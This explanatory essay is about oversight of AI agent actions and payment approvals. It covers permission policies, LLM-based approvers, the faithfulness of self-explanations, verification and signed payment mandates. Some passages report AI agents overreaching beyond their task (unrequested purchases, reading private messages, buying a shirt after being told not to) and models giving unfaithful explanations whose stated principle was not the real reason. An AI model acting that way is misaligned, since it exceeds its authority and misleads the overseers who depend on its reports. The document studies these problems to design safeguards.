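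The administrator can therefore check the rationale, but the trader can't. A good check needs what both of them know, because the trader probably knows whether the recipient is a genuine new supplier, and the administrator knows what the rule requires. The trader has to trust a colleague to check the reason, and that colleague may have written the rule. There can be good reasons for keeping the rule secret, because a trader who knew that large transfers needed approval could split one in two. But Ana is in the trader's position with her bank, and she has no colleague there to send the link to.

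### Rules people write for their own agents

Ana could write the rules for her assistant herself, acting as her own administrator. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this protects people. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

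One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model allowed 8 actions and referred 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
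|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model, then the person | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rule writers blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, they were 20.1 percentage points behind the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They were also 14.5 points behind the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They felt no less in control than the others.

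The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreaching actions came back to them as prompts. They approved two-thirds of those, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 actions that the task required. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only overreaching actions, yet just 10 of the 35 people chose it.

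No real money or data was at stake, and some of the overreach may have been welcome. All 31 rule writers asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. But rule writers also had the highest approval rate for each of the other six actions, and Yan can't say why. The later participants all went into the rule-writing group, which could have skewed the result, though the gap was larger, at 25 points, among people assigned at random.

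Supporters can reply that the four categories were too broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. Blockaid's *Introducing Recommended Policies for Cosigner* describes an existing commercial version for company crypto wallets, in which a language model drafts rules from a wallet's past transactions. Each draft comes with a rationale, a real transaction that it would have matched, and a count of matches, such as 14 of the last 20. Ordinary software works out the count by replaying the rule, so the user doesn't have to rely on the language model for it. No rule takes effect until a person approves it. The replay helps people see what a rule would have done to their usual payments, but it is less help in judging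 what the rule would do to a forgery if the wallet has never received one.

### Long lists, vague requests and published fraud rules

Rule lists also get long. *RCProb* (2026) reports that an existing method for turning tree models into rules produced an average of 25.7 rules, while a new method produced 14.5. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) points out that order matters too, because the fourteenth rule applies only if the first thirteen don't. *No silver bullet* argues that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and that even these models need explaining.

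Rudin answers that a large model can still give a short explanation of each decision. Ana needs only the rule that matched and some assurance that no earlier rule did. Fordefi's screen gives administrators that assurance rule by rule, but a customer who sees only one rule would have to trust that no earlier rule matched.

Other requests don't fit a rule of any length. If Ana asks her assistant to book the best hotel in Lisbon, she can add that it must cost under 200 euros and allow free cancellation, but plenty of bad hotels meet both conditions. Supporters could reasonably say that the rule is there to prevent expensive mistakes and that the assistant can choose the hotel. Rudin's case for simple models doesn't extend to that choice, since Rudin is writing about noisy tables of data and concedes that complex networks dominate in language.

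Even a plain rule may depend on a language model to apply it. People can read the rule "never spend money" without being able to read how the model decides what counts as spending. Yan built a tool that uses a language model to work out which of an agent's functions spend money, delete things and so on. In a simulation of "never" rules, the tool failed to stop 14% of the functions in the forbidden category.

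Publishing a fraud rule raises the same problem as giving out counterfactuals, since a forger who has read the midnight-to-six rule can wait until morning. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, it was probably badly designed, and that raising a credit score should require becoming a better borrower. That holds for loans, but not for the hour of a payment, which a thief can easily change. By Rudin's standard the hour is a poor basis for a rule, though it may catch a good deal of fraud while it stays secret. A bank could publish all its rules and give up such clues, or it could use readable rules and keep them secret. If it kept them secret, its analysts could check every decision, but Ana would be no better off than she was with the scoring model.

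## The case for letting a language model state its own reasons

Written rules work best when people can list the conditions in advance. With agents they often can't, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the person asked for. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example that asking a coding agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise it to force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A language model can draw this distinction from the conversation. Supporters of self-explanation argue that the model can also tell the person, in ordinary words, why it allowed or stopped the action.

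### What the approver sees and what it returns

When Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, OpenAI's Auto-review sends the approver a compact transcript and the exact action awaiting approval. The transcript typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The approver can look up missing context, though it rarely does. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the approver can allow low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has authorised clearly enough.

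A similar approver for Ana's bills would receive her message ("please pay the plumber"), the invoice the assistant found in her email, and the pending transfer. If the assistant had also looked up last year's invoice, the approver might answer, "Declined. Ana asked me to pay the plumber, but the last invoice gave a different account number." That is more useful to her than "new payee; unusual time" because she can compare the two invoices and ask whether the plumber has changed banks.

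The agent is usually the first to read a refusal. Auto-review passes the rationale back to Codex and tells it to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the approver, which allowed 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three. Nothing prompts a person to read the reasons for the 713 approvals, which would include any that were wrong.

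A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The approver also checks the retry and may refuse again if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a comparable approver. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use it from 14 August, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the approver receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It would receive the transfer that Ana's assistant proposed but not the emailed invoice, so it couldn't give a reason based on the invoice's contents.

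Anthropic explains that the approver scores each action for severity instead of writing an explanation, so when it blocks an action, most sessions show only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Some sessions use a model that writes a short explanation, which Anthropic advises users to treat as a hint about which destination or intention the approver was missing. Users can print the approver's rules, which are in plain prose, but they can't tell from the fixed text which rule stopped the action.

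### Why ask the model itself

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that self-explanations have advantages over other methods. They are accessible, can express complicated reasons, and allow people to ask follow-up questions. For example, a model could tell Ana that either the new payee or the night-time request would have been fine on its own, which SHAP's shares didn't show.

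Ana could ask further questions to clarify vague words. If she reads "this account is new", she can ask "new to whom?" and learn whether the approver knows anything beyond her own payment history. She could also ask whether the payment would go through at noon, but she should be more careful with that answer, because the model would be predicting its own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, by some of the same researchers, whose title refers to "the unreliability" of models' explanations of what would change their answer.

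The most ambitious argument for self-explanation is that a model may have some information, unavailable to anyone else, about how it reached a decision. If so, asking it could reveal reasons that outside methods such as LIME and SHAP would miss.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and they test explanations on that basis. Suppose a language model declined Ana's payment and would make the same four decisions as the scoring model in the earlier example. If its explanation mentions only that the payee was new, she will expect it to decline the same payment at noon, and she will be wrong. If the explanation also mentions that it was night, she will probably predict the noon decision correctly.

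In the experiment, a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, called the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question about another patient. It guesses how the first model will answer the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then divide the improvement in the predictor's accuracy by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain:

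$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. Accuracy rises by 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative number means they made predictions less accurate.

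Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The other four covered employees leaving their jobs, personal income, the results of a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas in which a vehicle will hit one group of people or another. The second question in a pair generally came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, because invented changes can produce medically impossible patients. Five models acted as predictors, and the main results are averages across them.

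Explanations from all 18 models made the predictors more accurate. The gain ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also fairly small. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5's gain was 28.4%. Very small models gave poor explanations, but among the commercial models, larger ones had no clear advantage.

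Letting a model reason for longer also made little difference, which is mildly encouraging for AI approvers because they have to be quick. Auto-review, for example, ran on GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting when Trębacz and colleagues described it.

Part of the gain came from reducing one kind of error: the predictors too often predicted that a change in the question would change the answer. When the first model had given the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. The two most accurate predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three, but they had less room to improve. Their gain was still nearly a quarter of the maximum possible.

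Even perfect explanations couldn't have scored 100%, because the models' answers are not fully consistent. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible score for two models by asking them the questions repeatedly. Both models' explanations scored less than half of that maximum, with Qwen 3 32B at 35.6% out of 77.8% and Gemma 3 27B at 34.9% out of 91.0%.

### When the stated principle fails

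Depending on the model, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The smallest models had the highest rates. The rates that Mayne and colleagues list for commercial models were between 6% and 9%.

One of these cases was a moral dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women. The principle still required the vehicle to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

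Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, although two models are less likely to reverse on the same question by chance. The men die in both of GPT-5.2's answers, which suggests that sex affected the decision and that the stated principle was not the real reason.

As with the loan applications, someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to be suspicious. The facts were right and the decision followed from the principle, so the answer would have failed only the third of Ana's checks.

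The moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. All the Gemma 3 models had negative gains on these dilemmas, meaning a predictor would have done better to ignore their explanations. On the income questions, changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a misleading explanation, but changes in race, sex or age were not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task, and usually aren't hiding a social bias. However, their experiments gave the models no obvious incentive to misreport, so they don't show what would happen if there were one. Tests that plant a hidden influence are a more direct way to look for unstated reasons.

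### How much of this is self-knowledge?

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family for this comparison.

| Model being predicted | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
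|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than those from outside models in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the outside models were stronger. This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that an observer doesn't have. But the outside explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain.

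Some of the remaining advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which a company could save and show to someone else. The Gemma models, the only ones that don't write out such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. That leaves perhaps a couple of points of advantage that only the model itself could have supplied.

The comparison also makes it harder to treat this gain as a measure of how faithfully an explanation describes the decision process. When Gemini explains its own answer to a question, it can't be reporting how GPT-5.2 reached the same answer. Yet in the table, explanations borrowed in this way predict the GPT-5 models' answers almost as well as those models' own explanations do. As in Rudin's reoffending example, an explanation can predict a model's answers without giving the real reason for them. A high gain therefore makes a stated reason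 more believable but doesn't show that it was the real one.

### People gained much less than models

The predictors in that experiment were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with people as well, using yes-or-no general-knowledge questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". The 28 volunteers saw a question and the answer from a "robot", actually GPT-4, a 2023 model. They guessed how the robot would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it.

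| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

On Mayne and colleagues' measure, that improvement of two percentage points is a gain of about 5%, lower than the gain for any of their 18 models. It amounts to roughly 15 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose far more, though some of that rise may have come from seeing the question a second time. The combination is still worrying for approvals, because a person who feels surer without being much more accurate is more likely to accept a wrong decision.

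Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. These gains aren't strictly comparable with the human ones, because the models could decline to guess and part of their improvement may come from guessing more often. The models are also poor substitutes for people as predictors. On the questions that both answered, the model and the person made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers.

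The volunteers' notes on their guesses suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible school students free or cheaper lunches, which a participant could use to predict the answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't covered. Sometimes a convincing detail led people away from a correct guess. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted the model's answer about police officers from it.

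By that standard, "Declined because the payee is new and it is after midnight" would be a good rationale for Ana. A fluent paragraph about unusual patterns and protecting her account would be longer and less useful for prediction. Hong and Roth's judges also did slightly better with a short justification written after the answer than with the model's longer step-by-step reasoning.

### From test questions to approvals

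Approving a payment is similar in some ways to the decisions in these tests. The answer is yes or no, and the payee, amount and hour could be three columns in one of the tables that Mayne and colleagues used. A bank could make up pairs from its many past payments and run them through its approver without moving any money. Publishing the gain would give customers some evidence about the approver's explanations in general.

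Agents' other actions are harder to test this way. An approver like Auto-review works from a conversation, and it isn't obvious what counts as a similar conversation with one thing changed. Mayne and colleagues show that a language model can write the altered versions when there is no table to draw on, but their main results don't depend on that method.

Approval decisions are also very lopsided. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, a predictor that always guessed "approve" would have been right on 713 of 720 requests without reading any explanations. Explanations could therefore correct only seven guesses, and Mayne and colleagues warn that the gain becomes erratic when there is so little room for improvement. They avoided this problem by choosing questions with a mix of correct answers. A bank would need to do something similar by testing many more refusals and borderline payments than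 it normally handles.

Even a high gain wouldn't show that an approver makes good decisions, since one that pays every daytime forgery could still describe that policy accurately. The gain is also an average, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases. A customer can't tell whether the rationale on their screen is one of the misleading ones. The model's stated confidence might help, since initial experiments by Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more helpful when the model was more confident. The models they tested are also no longer the latest. The newest Claude models among them were from the 4.5 family, while Anthropic says Claude Code's approver now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5.

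### Training models to explain themselves

Developers might improve explanations through training. Mayne and colleagues examined versions of one model, Olmo 3, from different stages of its training, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in the later stages. They suggest that developers could also use how much explanations improve predictors' accuracy as a training target. But the predictors would presumably be language models, and a model might then learn to write explanations that help other models much more than they help people. Hong and Roth's results suggest this is a real risk.

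Mayne and colleagues also point to research from 2025 and 2026 on training models to report their internal information more accurately, such as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li and colleagues, 2025). Mayne and colleagues think this training may carry over to explanations of decisions, but this has not yet been shown for approvers.

A related approach is to read the reasons from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2026) trains language models to interpret these numbers and describe them in words. This is aimed more directly at Ana's third question, because it starts from what happened inside the approver rather than from the approver's account of itself. But she would be reading one model's description of another model's activations, with no way to check it.

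## The case for checking the action instead of the reason

Some researchers and payment companies think Ana should check the payment itself instead of the reason for the decision. She knows what she asked her assistant to do, so she can compare that with the payee and the amount.

Fok and Weld (2023) provide the theory behind this view in *In Search of Verifiability*. They reviewed experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer, often with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. They argue that an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and that in most tasks this kind of verification isn't easy.

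### A maze and a fraud score

Fok and Weld give a maze as one example. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This is quicker than solving the maze, which may mean trying every corridor. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

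When answers are this easy to check, even a poor adviser can help. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible labels for each image. A person working alone gets 80% right and the AI gets 10% right, but the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct. They accept the correct answers and do the rest themselves, so their expected accuracy is

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

Ana can't check a fraud score the way she could check the drawn route. She may learn that her payment scored 70, including 35 points for the new payee and 25 for the hour. Those figures could describe the model's arithmetic perfectly whether the invoice was genuine or forged. Fok and Weld say that explanations also don't let people verify the answer in most tasks in this research, such as predicting reoffending or spotting fake reviews. Noisy data, which Rudin also discusses, make verification even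 harder. If two borrowers submit identical loan applications and only one repays, no explanation based on the applications could have shown which one would.

Fok and Weld list 29 experiments and judge whether the explanation in each allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the fraud study by Jesus and colleagues, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the theory very well. But Fok and Weld made these judgments after the studies had reported their results, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

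Verification can also be partial. If a drawn route runs into a wall, the person knows that this route fails, but not whether another works. If the last tenth of the route is missing, the drawing still saves most of the work. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit would hardly help, because the person needs the shortest routes to all three. Similarly, if an assistant claims to have found the cheapest flight, the price on the screen shows only what that flight costs, not whether another costs less.

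On this theory, whether a rationale is faithful matters less than whether Ana can use it to check the answer. A route through the maze is just as useful if a different program drew it afterwards. Fok and Weld limit this claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model and help people learn over time what a system is good at.

Although Ana can't verify that a payment is free of fraud, she can check that it is the one she meant to make. Banks in Europe already have to help customers with this narrower check.

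### Tying the approval to the payment

When a customer approves an online payment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) usually requires two different kinds of proof of identity. These can be something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The proof generates an authentication code that the bank can accept only once.

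The regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula. A simple method is for Ana's phone to calculate the code $c$ from a secret key $k$, the payment details and a number $n$ that it never uses twice:

$$c = F_k(\text{amount},\ \text{payee},\ n)$$

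The bank does the same calculation for the payment it is about to make. If Ana approved 480 euros to one account and the bank is about to send 4,800 euros, or to pay a different account, the codes won't match and the payment stops. She doesn't need to understand the formula, because it makes her approval valid only for the payment she agreed to.

This protection has gaps. Banks may skip the authentication for payments of up to 30 euros, within certain limits, and for payees the customer has put on a list of trusted beneficiaries. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the payees and the total, but the wording doesn't require it to cover how much each payee gets. That could matter if Ana's assistant asks for one approval to pay all her bills at the end of the month.

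### Who writes the text on the screen

Dynamic linking protects Ana only if her screen shows the payment that the code covers, so the regulation also requires banks to protect the integrity of what the payer sees. This matters even more with AI agents, because the agent that needs the approval may also write the request for it.

Suppose Ana's assistant writes "Pay the plumber's invoice, 480 euros". Ana would probably approve the payment. The assistant may treat this description as complete, but it doesn't mention that the account number is new. If the bank generates the text from the payment order, the account number appears whether or not the assistant would have included it. The bank can still show the assistant's explanation, provided it labels it as the assistant's.

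The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows that checking an action can fail if the display is wrong. On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in an attack that the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes to North Korea. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to approve a transfer from the wallet, but the attackers altered what those people saw. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the display showed a legitimate transaction while the signers were approving a different one.

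The signatures were genuine and came from authorised signers. Bybit said outside investigators found no sign of a break-in to its own systems, because the attackers had got in through the company that supplied the wallet software. Requiring several approvals gives little protection if everyone relies on the same false display. The signers also had a separate hardware device, but Communications of the ACM reports that they didn't check the full details on it. A second display helps only if people look at it and understand what it shows. Experimenters have since tested this with ordinary users.

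Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher quoted in the same article said such systems can struggle with this kind of deception because the resulting transaction may look normal.

AI approvers also seem to benefit from a trustworthy display. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports simulated tests of 15 language models. The models caught 30% of bad requests when the agent wrote the description and 98% when the text came from the actual call. In the second case they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how much Ana would notice.

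Payments suit this approach because the amount and the payee cover most of what Ana cares about. Other actions, such as sharing a folder or signing a complicated wallet transaction, may need a much longer description. Few people would read all of it every time, so it makes sense to have software do some of the comparing.

### Turning a rationale into claims that a server can test

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent still has to give a reason, but as separate claims in a fixed format. A server compares the claims with facts it obtained independently. The agent can add a summary in ordinary words, but the summary can't help get the action approved.

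For Ana's invoice, some of the comparisons might look like this.

| What the assistant claims | What the server compares it with | If they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| This is a single bank transfer | The actions that Ana's instruction allows | Deny |
| It pays 480 euros to this account | The transfer waiting to go out and the limits Ana set | Deny |
| The risk is low | The server's own risk rating for transfers | Review if the assistant understates it |
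| The details came from an emailed invoice | The server's record of outside material the assistant used | Deny if the assistant leaves it out |

The server first rejects any claims in a request that are badly formed or too long. It then looks up the current facts, puts them and the remaining claims into the same format, and compares the two item by item. Finally, it chooses an outcome and stores a short record of the comparison.

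If a comparison finds a match, the result is "allow", and if it finds a contradiction, the result is "deny". If a fact is missing, or the agent reports high uncertainty, the result is "review", and the action can't go ahead until somebody has looked at the request. The server applies the strictest result from all the comparisons, so one contradiction is enough to stop an action, however many other claims match.

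The agent's claims can't give it any extra authority. The server combines three decisions, where $d_0$ comes from the ordinary permissions, $d_E$ from the claims and $d_X$ from the final controls on the action:

$$d^{*}=\max\{d_0,\ d_E,\ d_X\},\qquad \text{allow}<\text{review}<\text{deny}$$

Because the formula always takes the strictest of the three, even perfect claims can't get an action approved if the permissions forbid it. An agent also gains nothing by reporting that it is confident, although reporting high uncertainty sends the request to review. This avoids much of the difficulty with self-explanations, since the server's decision doesn't depend on whether the claims describe how the agent reached its own.

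For amounts, the actual payment must be no larger than the claim, and the claim must be no larger than what the user authorised:

$$\text{actual}\le\text{claimed}\le\text{authorised}$$

Suppose Ana has authorised up to 500 euros for the plumber.

| Actual payment | Assistant's claim | Ana's limit | Result for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| €480 | €480 | €500 | Match |
| €480 | €48 | €500 | Deny, because the claim understates the payment |
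| €480 | €600 | €500 | Deny, because the claim goes beyond Ana's limit |
| €4,800 | €4,800 | €500 | Deny, because the payment and the claim both exceed the limit |
| €480 | €480 | The server can't retrieve it | Review |

In the third row, the payment itself is within the limit, but the server denies it because anyone who accepted the assistant's description would be agreeing to more than Ana allowed. In the fourth row, the assistant describes the payment accurately, but Ana never authorised it.

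The amount, the payee and everything else must match before the money is released, and a high-risk action goes to review even if they all do. If Ana then approves the payment, the server is supposed to look up the facts and make every comparison again, in case something changed while she was deciding. Zhu and Wang haven't tested that last stage.

The system also needs a reliable record of the plumber's account number. If Ana's instruction includes the number from last year's invoice, the server will deny a payment to a new one. That would stop a forger, but also an honest plumber who had changed banks. If she only said "pay the plumber", the server has no account number to compare and should ask her. If the assistant copied the number from a forged invoice into her instruction, and she confirmed it without noticing, the payment would pass every comparison.

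### What the tests found

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios based on eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense or deleting a record. In 96 of them, the request contained a serious contradiction. They ran the scenarios through the full system and three weaker versions.

| What the server required | Contradictory requests allowed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Any written justification | 60 (62.5%) |
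| Claims in the correct format | 55 (57.3%) |
| Claims that match the pending action | 35 (36.5%) |
| Claims that also match the user's instruction, the policy and the other facts | 0 |

The first version blocked 36 of the requests, all because high-risk actions always went to review and none because of the justifications. The third version shows why it isn't enough for an explanation to match the action, since an assistant can accurately describe a payment that nobody asked for.

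The full system also sent all 32 scenarios with smaller problems to review. Of the eight with no problem, it allowed five and sent three to review because the actions were sensitive.

These results are much less impressive than a 100% detection rate would normally be. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and defined the correct outcomes by the same rules that the system applies. The test therefore shows that the software follows its specification, but not how it would perform on requests written by somebody else. No people took part, and none of the actions ran. Both researchers are affiliated with Accentrust, the company behind related software, and they disclose this as a potential competing interest.

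One test used material from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agent security, including 12 banking requests that served somebody else's goal instead of the user's. The full system denied all 12, but even the weakest version would have held them for review because they were high-risk. The full system's extra comparisons gave a clearer diagnosis but didn't stop any additional requests.

Getting language models to produce the claims was harder. Four models tried to write them for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The system reached the intended outcome on 71 of the 96 first attempts, and the online service caused eight of the 25 failures. Two models succeeded every time, while the smallest succeeded on 7 of 24. When the models received feedback and tried again, the total fell from 71 to 66. The system approved none of the attempts that should have ended in a denial, so these errors would mostly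 cause delays. But a model that often fills in the form incorrectly would send people many harmless requests to review, and they might start approving them without much thought.

Zhu and Wang also warn that a record labelled "verified" could make reviewers too confident when the server's facts are wrong. They recommend prominently showing the action's limits and any failed comparisons. They would measure how often reviewers approve unsafe actions, rather than how much reviewers trust the system.

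### Signed records of what the customer asked for

A server can compare a payment with Ana's instruction only if it has a trustworthy copy of that instruction. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which somebody tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment company has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

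Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to connect them with digitally signed records called mandates. A signature lets other companies confirm who approved a record and detect any later changes. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Both contain a hash, a short string calculated from the shop's checkout details. Changing the price or an item changes the hash, which reveals the alteration.

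If Ana is present, she sees the final purchase and signs for it. If she isn't, she can sign a set of conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against her conditions. AP2 requires deterministic code for these checks, even when a company uses an AI agent for the rest of the sale.

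It also requires a "Trusted Surface", a screen that shows Ana what she is signing and that a language model may not run. The shopping agent still assembles the contents of the mandate, but it can't control how the screen presents them. This is the same principle as having the bank generate the text from the payment order.

The agent still has to turn Ana's words into conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the agent must repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must confirm it. Luitel suggests that the agent's provider should also keep the original words, so that investigators can compare them with the conditions. That would help after a mistake, but beforehand Ana has to notice if the agent has turned "pay the plumber" into "pay the account on this invoice".

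Some instructions are hard to turn into conditions. In an example from AP2's documentation, a customer asks an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but somebody has to decide which rows count as "close to the main stage" before it can check the seats. If the request isn't specific enough, the shop can require the customer to come back and confirm.

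American Express published a similar system, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. According to ABC Money, it first records the customer's instructions and limits, such as the shop and the maximum budget, and the customer approves them. It then creates an identifier and a token that serves as proof of the approval. The agent uses the token to get a payment credential in place of the card number, and the identifier and token help check that the purchase stays within the approved instructions. The system had no live integrations when American Express released it.

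American Express also plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake, such as a purchase that differs from the approved instructions. Under the terms on American Express's *The next generation of commerce*, claims may not be available where the instruction is "subjective or non-verifiable", such as "best" or "really nice". So if Ana asks for the best hotel in Lisbon under 200 euros, she may have a claim if the agent spends 300, but probably not if it books a bad hotel for 180.

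This limit is reasonable for a card company, which can't investigate whether every hotel was nice enough. But people often use an agent because they don't want to spell out what "best" means. The signed record protects the parts of the instruction that Ana could have checked fairly easily herself. It does much less for the judgement she delegated, and it doesn't by itself determine who pays when something goes wrong.

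### When the payment is permitted but still wrong

The main objection to this view is that it replaces Ana's question with an easier one. A signed instruction and an accurate screen can show her what will happen and whether she allowed it, but not why a risk model declined the payment or whether making it is wise.

Even if Ana confirms the 480 euros and the new account, and both match, the scoring model can still give the payment 70 and decline it. Even a perfect approval screen would not answer her question about that score. Besides dynamic linking, European rules require banks to monitor payments for fraud. A bank that wants to let low-risk payments through without the usual authentication must also give each payment a risk score, based on factors such as spending history and location.

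The forged invoice is a more serious problem. The screen shows the real amount and the real account number, Ana approves them, and the code is valid. The bank then sends the forger exactly the payment she authorised. She has checked the account number, but not whether the account belongs to her plumber.

Supporters can reply that a rationale wouldn't have settled this either, and that the screen at least shows Ana the account number to read out when she phones the plumber. The bank can also check whether the payee's name matches the account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). If the forged invoice uses the plumber's name but the account belongs to somebody else, a mismatch warning would give Ana more information than "new payee; unusual time".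 A matching name wouldn't prove that the invoice was genuine, though, because the account could belong to another person with the same name.

A bank can also combine checking the action with scoring the risk. In Zhu and Wang's formula, the risk score could be one of the ordinary controls. A high score could then stop a payment that matched Ana's instruction, but a payment that didn't match would stay blocked however low its score.

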